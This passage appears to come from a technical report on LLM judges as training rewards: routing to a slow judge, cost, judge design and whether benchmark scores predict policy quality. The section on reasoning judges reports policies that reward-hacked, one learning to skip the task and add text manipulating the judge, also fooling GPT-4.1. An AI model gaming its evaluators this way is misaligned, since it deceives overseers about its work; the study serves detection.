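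## Can the slow judge be kept for the hard cases?

A small judge can judge every pair first and pass only the doubtful ones to the large judge, an arrangement that researchers call routing. The saving depends on how many pairs the small judge passes on, and the quality depends on whether those are the pairs it would have got wrong.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, tried this in policy training. Their fast model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned on 6,766 pairs of answers with human preferences. Given a prompt and two answers, it outputs a number in a single pass for how much better the first answer is. The slow judge was DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length and then picks the better answer or declares a tie.

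### Why the fast model compares pairs

Uncertainty is hard to measure in a scalar reward model, though such a model would seem simpler. The usual method is to train several models and see how much they disagree, but one scalar model could score every answer 5 points higher than another and still rank the answers identically. Predicting which of two answers wins avoids this problem, because it is an ordinary classification task with established measures of uncertainty.

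Training doesn't need absolute rewards either. Xu and colleagues used RLOO, which is similar to GRPO but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In both methods, a rollout's advantage depends only on reward differences within its group, so the program can take each difference from whichever judge handled that pair. It uses the fast model's number as it is and converts a verdict from DeepSeek-R1 to +2, 0 or −2, which correspond to win probabilities of 88, 50 and 12 per cent.

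### How the router measures doubt

The fast model can have low confidence for two reasons. The answers may be about equally good, in which case people would disagree too and a better judge may not help. Or the pair may be unlike anything in the training data, in which case a better judge probably will help. The router is meant to identify pairs of the second kind.

It uses a method called the spectral-normalised Gaussian process. The final layer turns the model's internal summary of a pair into 4,096 features, $\phi$, and a weighted sum of these gives a raw reward difference, $g$. After training, one more pass over the training pairs records in a matrix $\Sigma$ which combinations of features the model has seen little of. For a new pair, the uncertainty $u$ and the final prediction $p$ are

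$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\,\phi^{\top}\Sigma\,\phi}, \qquad p = \frac{g}{u}$$

with $\lambda$ set to 10. A familiar pair has a $u$ close to 1, and an unfamiliar one has a larger $u$, which pulls the prediction towards zero. With $g = 3$, the first answer's chance of winning is 95 per cent when $u$ is 1 but 88 per cent when $u$ is 1.5. If $u$ exceeds a threshold, the pair goes to DeepSeek-R1.

This method needs only one model and one pass, and it lowered the fast model's accuracy by less than a point. A simpler rule would send every pair with $p$ close to zero to the slow judge, without a special layer. Xu and colleagues didn't test that rule, so their results don't show that measuring unfamiliarity is worth the added complexity.

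### Accuracy against random routing

They compared their router with one that sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs to DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, the test with subtle errors and misleading style.

| Test | Pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | None | 87.3 | 87.3 |
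| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2 | 87.5 |
| RewardBench | 24.1% | 90.6 | 88.2 |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6 | 89.1 |
| RewardBench | All | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| RM-Bench | None | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| RM-Bench | 26.7% | 76.6 | 73.5 |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| RM-Bench | All | 88.1 | 88.1 |

On RewardBench, sending a quarter of the calls to the slow judge kept two thirds of its advantage over the fast one. On RM-Bench, a similar share kept 43 per cent, which is well above what random routing achieved but far short of the slow judge's full quality.

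Comparing the router with random routing at equal numbers of calls also overstates the router's advantage, because DeepSeek-R1 took longer on the uncertain pairs. Routing the most uncertain 24.1 per cent of RewardBench took 540 seconds, and routing a random 42.5 per cent took 541. At equal time, the router led by 1.5 points (90.6 against 89.1), compared with 2.4 at equal numbers of calls. These times depend heavily on the remote service, which accepted only 200 requests a minute, so a team with its own judge server could see a different pattern.

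### Wrong and confident

Routing can't correct the fast model's mistakes on familiar pairs, because those pairs aren't sent to the slow judge. With 44.1 per cent of RM-Bench routed to DeepSeek-R1, 18.1 per cent of the verdicts were still wrong, compared with 11.9 per cent when DeepSeek-R1 judged every pair. If DeepSeek-R1's errors were spread evenly over the test, only about 5 of those 18 points came from routed pairs. The other 13 would be the fast model's mistakes on pairs that weren't routed, or 40 per cent of all the mistakes it made before routing. Even if all of DeepSeek-R1's errors fell among the routed pairs, routing would have missed nearly a fifth of the fast model's mistakes.

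The remaining mistakes are also the worst kind for training. RM-Bench has easy, normal and hard versions of each comparison, and in the hard version the worse answer has the more attractive style. The fast model scored 44.9 per cent on the hard comparisons, below chance, so style systematically misled it. Routing closed 94 per cent of the gap to DeepSeek-R1 on easy comparisons, 77 per cent on normal ones and 60 per cent on hard ones. A policy trained with this router could still raise its reward by writing in the style that the fast model scores highly.

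As the policy changes, its text may become less like the fast model's training data, which should raise $u$ and send more pairs to the slow judge. I would not count on this to catch a fault such as excessive length, since long answers are common in preference data. One precaution is to also send the slow judge a small random sample of the pairs with low $u$. This uses calls less efficiently than routing by $u$, but it would show how often the two judges disagree on those pairs.

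### What the policies gained

For policy training, Xu and colleagues used four rollouts per prompt and 19,456 prompts, which makes 116,736 pairs. The policy also started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Training signal | Pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 24.5 | 22.31 |
| Fast model alone | 0% | 28.1 | 25.40 |
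| Most uncertain pairs | 6.6% | 28.9 | 26.28 |
| Random pairs | 6.4% | 26.5 | 25.70 |
| Most uncertain pairs | 9.0% | 28.9 | 26.34 |
| Random pairs | 9.3% | 27.7 | 25.14 |
| Most uncertain pairs | 18.3% | 29.8 | 26.45 |
| Random pairs | 17.5% | 28.5 | 25.98 |

Uncertainty-based routing led at all three shares on both tests, by 1.2 to 2.4 points on Arena-Hard and by about 0.5 to 1.2 points on AlpacaEval 2. The confidence intervals on Arena-Hard extend roughly 2 points either way, so most of these leads are within the margin of error. Random routing at 6.4 per cent did worse than the fast model alone, which is hard to explain except by chance. A small real benefit is plausible because the lead appeared in every setting, but each setting had only one training run.

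The table also lacks the most useful row, a policy trained with DeepSeek-R1 judging every pair. Without it, we can't tell whether 18 per cent of the calls kept most of the slow judge's benefit or only a little.

A threshold chosen on a benchmark may not suit training. A threshold of 1.30 sent 42.5 per cent of RewardBench and 44.1 per cent of RM-Bench to the slow judge, but only 9.0 per cent of the policy's own pairs, which were evidently more familiar. Xu and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold during training so that the slow judge can handle the number of requests. Each batch in their runs had 1,536 pairs. At 200 requests a minute, sending all of them would have taken nearly eight minutes, while the largest share sent, about 276 pairs, took roughly a minute and a half.

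### The bill for 28 comparisons

Eight rollouts make 28 pairs. Suppose that a fast verdict costs a twentieth of a slow one and that the router passes on a quarter of the pairs. The fast verdicts then cost as much as 1.4 slow calls, and the 7 routed pairs bring the total to 8.4. That is 70 per cent less than 28 slow calls. In general, the cost as a fraction of the full comparison is

$$c + q\,h$$

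where $c$ is the price of a fast verdict relative to an average slow one, $q$ is the share of pairs routed, and $h$ allows for routed pairs that take longer than average. On RewardBench, the most uncertain quarter took about 1.8 times as long as the average pair. With that figure the cost is 0.05 + 0.25 × 1.8 = 0.50, and the saving falls to 50 per cent. Having the fast model read each pair in both orders, as Xu and colleagues did, doubles $c$ and lowers the saving to 45 per cent.

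Keeping the slow judge for hard cases can increase the total arithmetic if the fast judge is too large. In FAIR's setting, each comparison has about 360 tokens left to read once the engine has cached the shared passage. A dense 8-billion-parameter model needs about 85 per cent as much arithmetic to read them as GPT-OSS-120B needs to read them and write 300 tokens of reasoning, because GPT-OSS-120B activates only 5.1 billion parameters per token. If the 8-billion-parameter model judged every pair and a quarter then went to GPT-OSS-120B, the total would be 10 per cent more arithmetic than sending every pair to GPT-OSS-120B. Routing might still shorten the wait, since the fast model writes nothing. With a 1-billion-parameter fast model, the total would fall to about 36 per cent of the arithmetic needed to send every pair to GPT-OSS-120B.

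### One judge with two speeds

A team can also keep a single judge and let it skip the reasoning. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FairJudge*, trained judges with a full mode, which writes out reasoning before the decision, and a fast mode, which outputs only the decision. Part of the training rewarded the fast mode for reaching the same verdict as the full mode. They timed 1,000 judgments on one RTX 4090, a consumer GPU:

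| Judge | Full mode | Fast mode | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 16 min 52 s | 1 min 19 s | 12.8 |
| 4B | 8 min 24 s | 39 s | 12.9 |
| 2B | 4 min 5 s | 18 s | 13.6 |

The paper calls the loss of accuracy "marginal" but gives no accuracy figure for judging without reasoning, and the team did not train a policy with these judges. Still, the times suggest that when compute is limited, skipping the reasoning is better than using a smaller judge. The 8B judge without reasoning was three times as fast as the 2B judge with reasoning. With reasoning, the 8B judge agreed with human annotators on 76.8 per cent of one test set and the 2B judge on 71.5 per cent, so the 8B judge could lose 5 points by skipping its reasoning and still match the 2B judge.

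A 13-fold speedup on one GPU may be much smaller in training. In Song and colleagues' runs, where the judges read long answers, written critiques took only 1.6 times as long as a scalar reward model's single pass.

How much accuracy a judge loses without reasoning depends on the task and the model. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) finds that reasoning helps with mathematics and code, where the judge has to check intermediate steps. On factual recall and short questions, judges with and without reasoning usually agree. Reasoning sometimes makes the verdict worse by bringing in irrelevant considerations. These patterns come from an analysis of individual cases, but they fit the NVIDIA results, in which a one-token judge did worse than a reasoning judge only on mathematics and code.

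*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that most judges became less consistent when they had to answer without an explanation, even on clear-cut comparisons. On difficult ones, Qwen3-30B deteriorated by 52 per cent, while a few of the strongest models, such as DeepSeek-V3, held steady or improved slightly. A large judge may therefore be able to skip its reasoning on many pairs, but a small judge, which a team would choose for speed, may need it more.

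### Model, explanation and order

Settings unrelated to routing can change both the price and the accuracy of a verdict. In *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025) tested 4,480 combinations of model, prompt, temperature and answer order against human preferences. They tried every combination on 400 comparisons, kept the best 1,200 for a longer test, and ran only the best 400 on all 3,548 comparisons. Dropping weak combinations early cut the cost of the search by about two thirds, to roughly 2,100 dollars.

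The choice of model mattered most, and larger models were generally better. With the same prompt, Qwen2.5 agreed with people 45 per cent of the time at 7 billion parameters, 48 per cent at 32 billion and 50 per cent at 72 billion. Ties counted as a third outcome, so random guessing would score 33 per cent. The output format mattered almost as much, and the best was a score from 0 to 10 for each of the two answers. Averaging over both orders of the answers also helped. Asking the judge for an explanation, or for its own answer to the prompt, reduced agreement with people.

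That last finding seems to contradict the work on consistency, but the two studies measured different things, and a judge can be consistent and still wrong. The explanations were also short (the example prompt limited them to three sentences) and came from models not specially trained to reason. Salinas and colleagues warn that reasoning models could change the conclusion.

Good settings can lower the cost of judging with little loss of agreement. The best large judge from the search reached 49 per cent agreement at 0.48 dollars per 1,000 judgments. GPT-4o mini, prompted to answer the question itself before judging, reached 50 per cent at 1.20 dollars, a difference in agreement that is within the margin of error.

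More recent models vary even more in price. Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, used the tuned prompt with current models on English questions. They measured agreement with people by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

| Judge | Kappa | Dollars per 1,000 judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.15 | 4.16 |
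| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.14 | 4.07 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| Skywork-Critic-70B (fine-tuned judge) | 0.08 | 0.74 |

All these kappas are low, but preferences between strong models are noisy, and the researchers' own annotations reached only about 0.2. Each kappa is uncertain by about 0.03, so the top few judges are practically tied, but their prices differ widely. At these prices, the 61.4 million comparisons in one of FAIR's full runs would cost about 15,000 dollars with Gemma and about 256,000 with Qwen3.5-122B. Switching to a cheaper judge could save as much as an elaborate router, with no measurable loss in this test.

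Lushtaku and colleagues offer explanations and order swaps as options but didn't measure how much either helps. An order swap probably helps less in a full comparison, where random placement already evens out much of the position bias, than when a single verdict decides the outcome.

### Fewer rollouts to compare

The program can reduce the number of comparisons by dropping some rollouts before judging. Dropping 4 of 16 leaves 66 pairs instead of 120, or 45 per cent fewer. Exact duplicates are safe to drop for DPO, since either copy would make the same training pair, but they are probably rare among continuations of 128 tokens. Obvious failures, such as text stuck in a loop, are more useful to look for because a one-token check could find them. But a failure is also a natural choice for the rejected answer, so the program might keep one for that purpose and use the judge only to find the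 best rollout. Xiao and colleagues' results suggest that such an easy rejected answer may not be ideal.

Stopping early saves less than one might expect if the program must identify the best and worst rollouts with certainty. With eight rollouts and a judge that makes no mistakes, the second-best rollout loses only once, so win counts can't confirm which rollout is best until the best has played all seven of its matches. The worst must also play all seven of its matches. Together these come to 13 matches, even if the program happens to pick the right two rollouts to test from the start. The pairing method needs only 10 because it assumes that a rollout that has lost once can't be the best.

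For DPO, a more promising design is a cascade, in which a fast model scores all the rollouts and the slow judge compares only those with the highest and lowest scores. With 16 rollouts, comparing the top three with each other and the bottom three with each other takes six slow calls. Suppose the fast scores put two random rollouts in the right order 69 per cent of the time, with random errors, and the slow judge makes no errors. The fast scores alone would give a gap of about 2.0 standard deviations between the chosen and rejected answers. The six slow calls would raise it to about 3.0, compared with 3.5 if the slow judge compared all 120 pairs.

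This calculation, which is not a training result, assumes that the fast model's errors are random. If the fast model scores long answers too highly, the top three may all be long, and the slow judge can only choose among them.

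## Does a judge that tests well also train well?

A judge's benchmark score measures how well it agrees with labels on a fixed set of answers, usually written by other models. Over hundreds or thousands of steps, training favours whatever the judge scores highest, so in effect it searches for answers that the judge overrates.

A simple model gives an idea of how much overrating to expect. Suppose a rollout's score is its true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed, and let $r$ be the correlation between score and quality. When a rollout scores above average, the share of that lead which comes from error is, on average,

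$$1 - r^2$$

A judge that puts 80 per cent of random pairs in the right order has an $r$ of 0.81, so about 35 per cent of the winner's apparent lead is error. The harm this does depends on whether the errors are random or come from a consistent bias, and a benchmark score doesn't distinguish the two.

During training, the policy's answers drift away from the kind of text in the benchmark. The judge may be less accurate on the policy's answers even at the start. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trained one reward model that correctly ranked 76.2 per cent of pairs from a public dataset, but only 58.7 per cent of pairs from the policy it would be used to train.

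### Judges with and without reasoning

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a March 2026 study from Meta and Yale, followed policies for up to 1,200 training steps. The "gold-standard" judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored answers from 0 to 9. Smaller judges learned from those scores and then trained the policies, which GPT-OSS-120B later graded.

The smaller judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The non-reasoning judges learned to output a score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning and scores (distillation), and were then trained using GRPO with a reward for matching its scores. Because reasoning takes a lot of compute, the largest reasoning judge had 8 billion parameters.

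The team then used GRPO, with eight rollouts per prompt, to train three policies: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up severely reward hacking. Most eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the training judge, while their scores from GPT-OSS-120B fell. Larger judges generally delayed this fall and let the GPT-OSS-120B scores peak higher, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it. The team also tried four strengths of a penalty for drifting from the starting policy, and none prevented it.

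With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the scores from GPT-OSS-120B kept rising. They rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, and then much faster. (A 1.7B reasoning judge only made the hacking less severe.)

None of this was predictable from the judges' test results. Agreement in this table is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 is perfect agreement with GPT-OSS-120B and 0 is chance:

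| Judge | Agreement on the test set | GPT-OSS-120B's scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from GPT-OSS-120B | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, with distillation | 85.9 | Rose |
| 8B, reasoning, with distillation | 89.3 | Rose |

The judge with the highest agreement led to reward hacking. The third and fourth judges had nearly the same agreement but opposite results. Both wrote out reasoning, but only the fourth had learned it from GPT-OSS-120B.

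### How the policies earned their high scores

The Llama policy had learned to avoid the task and add text that led the judge to give a high score anyway. It did this in all of the more than 100 answers that the researchers inspected. The judge's prompt already contained a warning about manipulative answers, and stronger warnings did not help.

The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which played no part in the training. GPT-4.1 is an evaluator for Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark that uses different prompts and compares answers in pairs. The policy scored 89.6 per cent on the creative-writing prompts, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2, and 39.1 on the hard prompts. A Llama policy trained with a pairwise reasoning judge scored higher, with 90.8 on creative writing and 86.2 on the hard prompts, and had also learned to manipulate the evaluator. The two Qwen policies did not reach the same level on this benchmark.

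So "rose" in the table doesn't mean that training succeeded. The scores may have risen because distillation gave the small judges GPT-OSS-120B's weaknesses along with its reasoning. A policy that learned to exploit a small judge would then also exploit GPT-OSS-120B, while policies trained against the other judges would have found weaknesses that GPT-OSS-120B did not share. The study doesn't test this directly, but it does show that a high score from GPT-OSS-120B, which was both judge and evaluator in FAIR's quality runs, can be misleading.

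*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) made the older pattern familiar, in which the training reward rises while true quality falls. It also used a stronger model as the gold standard and found no measurable benefit, by that standard, from penalising drift from the starting policy. This work made a gap between the training reward and the gold-standard score the usual warning sign of reward hacking. The 2026 results show that reward hacking can occur without this gap, because a policy can get undeservedly high scores from both the training judge and the gold standard.

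### Shorter reasoning and pairwise verdicts

A team that wants faster verdicts might shorten the judge's reasoning. The March 2026 study trained three versions of its 8B judge, which wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens of reasoning. Their agreement with GPT-OSS-120B was 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3 respectively. The version with the shortest reasoning led to the worst reward hacking. Policies trained with the middle version scored higher with GPT-OSS-120B than those trained with the shortest, but on average lower than those trained with the longest.

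Going from 982 tokens to 200 would cut the judge's output by about 80 per cent. It is unclear how much real quality would be lost, because the policies trained with the longest reasoning got their high scores through manipulation.

The results were similar with pairwise judges. After fine-tuning, an 8B judge without reasoning agreed with GPT-OSS-120B on 90.0 per cent of pairs, and one with reasoning agreed on 94.8 per cent. Training with the first judge led to severe reward hacking, while training with the second produced the manipulative policy that did so well on Arena-Hard-V2. Training took about six times as long with a pairwise judge as with a pointwise one. Judging eight rollouts takes 28 pairwise calls or 8 pointwise ones, which is only 3.5 times as many, so something else must explain the rest of the difference, perhaps longer prompts or comparisons in both orders.

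### One pair or several candidates

Most benchmarks ask a judge for the better of two answers, but online DPO needs the best and the worst of a whole group. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, tested judges on both kinds of task. They used the work of research agents, which are systems that search for information and write reports. Each of their 472 pairs consists of an original and a copy into which a language model had inserted one flaw, either in the agent's reasoning, in its use of tools or in the final report. The judge scored the two versions separately and was right if the original got the higher score. The table gives the percentage of correct results for three of the 14 judges:

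| Judge | Reasoning | Tool use | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7 | 27.3 | 46.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4 | 54.5 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0 | 1.5 | 39.5 |

No judge exceeded 55 per cent in any of the three categories. A tie counts as a failure, so these figures can't be compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Qwen3-32B is very unlikely to have preferred the flawed version in all 140 reasoning pairs, so it must have scored the two versions equally in many of them. For DPO, a tie between a sound answer and a flawed one is less harmful than a preference for the flawed one.

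Accuracy dropped further when the original had to outscore four to seven flawed versions at once. The drop was largest for the long records of agents' work and smaller for the final reports.

Some drop in accuracy is unavoidable as groups get larger, because each extra candidate is another chance for the judge to overrate a flawed version. If a judge gets half of the pairs right and its results are independent, the original beats four flawed versions 6 per cent of the time and seven less than 1 per cent of the time. The real drop should be smaller, because every comparison involves the same original and so the results are not independent. But accuracy for a group can never be higher than accuracy for the hardest pair in it.

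Judging errors matter less in DPO than in this test, since choosing the second-best rollout does little harm. FAIR's short continuations may also be easier to judge than an agent's full record. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 37.1 to 55.7 per cent on agents' reasoning and from 38.0 to 55.3 per cent on reports when it saw a single step or passage instead of the whole text.

### How well benchmarks predict training results

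Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark in which a reward model usually has to pick the one correct answer out of four. They then checked whether scores on the benchmark predicted anything useful.

Benchmark scores predicted how well reward models chose among finished answers. In one study, each of 113 reward models picked the answer it rated highest out of 16 for prompts from seven other tests. The correlation between a model's benchmark score and the quality of its picks was 0.87.

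In training, however, higher benchmark accuracy helped only up to a point. The team used 17 of the reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO. The policy averaged 54.1 over nine tests before this training, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3. The weakest reward models gave poorer results, but those with benchmark accuracy anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies at about the DPO level.

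Some reward models with top benchmark scores barely improved the policy. They came from a different line of models than the policy, such as Llama Instruct instead of Tulu, or were trained on preference data with a different mix of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise teams to train their own base model with the recipe of a high-scoring reward model, rather than use that reward model directly. They found that scores on other benchmarks were also only weakly linked to training results. An earlier paper, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), reported a negative correlation between original RewardBench scores and training results among the best reward models.

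If the flat range also holds for judges that compare rollouts, a faster judge could lose several points on a benchmark and still train an equally good policy. However, the team reported each policy at its best point during training, so a reward model that let the policy collapse later would look just as good as one that didn't.

### The spread of rewards

Razin and colleagues offer one reason why accuracy predicts so little. Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, but many reinforcement-learning methods also depend on how far apart they are. For a prompt $x$, a policy $\pi$ and a reward function $R$, the spread is

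$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(x, y)\right]$$

which is the variance of the reward over answers that the policy is likely to write. If nearly all of these get the same reward, the policy has almost nothing to learn from, even if the tiny differences between them are in the right order. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the spread to the power of −1/3. Dividing the spread by 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer.

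To test the theory, the team used a strong reward model, ArmoRM, as the "true" reward. They trained five weaker reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and other models' answers. They also made a compressed copy of the true reward that ranked answers the same way but with smaller differences between their scores. The table leaves out two of the mixtures.

| Reward | Spread | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other answers |
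|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The policy was Pythia-2.8B, and each result is the average of three runs. The policy improved more slowly with the compressed reward than with less accurate reward models. In the first couple of epochs, even the uncompressed true reward improved it less than one of the less accurate models did. With longer training, the gains from the less accurate models levelled off earlier and could reverse through reward hacking.

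After one epoch, improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with spread, −0.51 with accuracy on other models' answers, and 0.94 with a combination of spread and accuracy. The correlations cover only a handful of reward models, including the compressed one, which the team designed to be accurate and slow, so the negative figure doesn't mean that accuracy does harm.

A large spread is also no use if the reward model is inaccurate. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the largest spread produced the largest gain in its own reward, but true quality did not rise to match because the model's accuracy was poor.

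The experiments mainly used RLOO. Compressing the rewards uniformly would not affect GRPO, which rescales them, or DPO, which uses only their order. With either of these methods, only ties would still be a problem.

Comparing schemes by the spread of their rewards can also be misleading. If each rollout is compared with a pivot and has an even chance of beating it, the rewards are 0 or 1, with a variance of 0.25. If an error-free judge compares all eight rollouts with each other, the variance is only 0.11, though the ranking is much finer. A team testing a faster scheme would learn more from the share of groups without a usable pair and from the judge's accuracy on the policy's own rollouts.

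### What a fair test must report

The main result of any test has to be the quality of the trained policy, since none of the judge's own scores predicts it reliably. The test should compare judges at equal total compute, counting generation, judging, policy updates and judge training. In the March 2026 study, a run with a reasoning judge used 64 A100 GPUs for about 120 hours, or roughly 7,700 GPU-hours, and half of those GPUs only served the judge. The reported times suggest that training a reasoning judge took another 800 to 1,500 GPU-hours, not counting the labels from GPT-OSS-120B. Comparing judges after the same number of steps would ignore this compute. A fair test should let a team with a faster judge use the compute it saves for more steps or larger groups.

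But extra steps also give the policy more time to learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. The team should therefore report quality throughout training, including well past the point where the training reward levels off. If the March 2026 study had stopped at step 500, it would have missed the sudden rise that led the researchers to discover the manipulation. The team should also decide in advance which checkpoint counts as the result, because the one with the highest training reward may be the one that exploits the judge most.

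The evaluator should not be the training judge or a model that supplied the training judge's labels. GPT-4.1 was neither, yet it still overrated the policy's outputs, so using a different language model as the evaluator is not enough. Tests with fixed answers help, but they cover only part of what makes a text good.

People also need to read the output. If a fault affects 5 per cent of answers, a random sample of 60 has a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one. Measuring a small difference in quality takes a larger sample. With 400 blind comparisons between two policies, the margin of error on the win rate is still about 5 percentage points.

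A difference between two judges is hard to detect if it is smaller than the difference between two runs with the same judge, which may have been the case in the tournament experiments. Suppose that repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of 3 points. The difference between two judges then has a standard error of 4.2 points with one run per judge, and 1.9 points with five runs each. One run per judge could be enough to detect a loss as large as the 12 points in FAIR's quality runs, but not a loss of 2 or 3 points, which is about what a good shortcut might cause.

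Five full runs per judge may be too expensive. A team could instead repeat smaller runs to estimate the variation, then run the full size once or twice, if the small runs last long enough for reward hacking to appear. The team could also regularly have the slow judge and a few people rate a random sample of the latest rollouts. If the fast judge's agreement with the people falls while its rewards keep rising, the policy is probably exploiting it, and the slow judge's ratings of the same rollouts would show whether it overrates them too.
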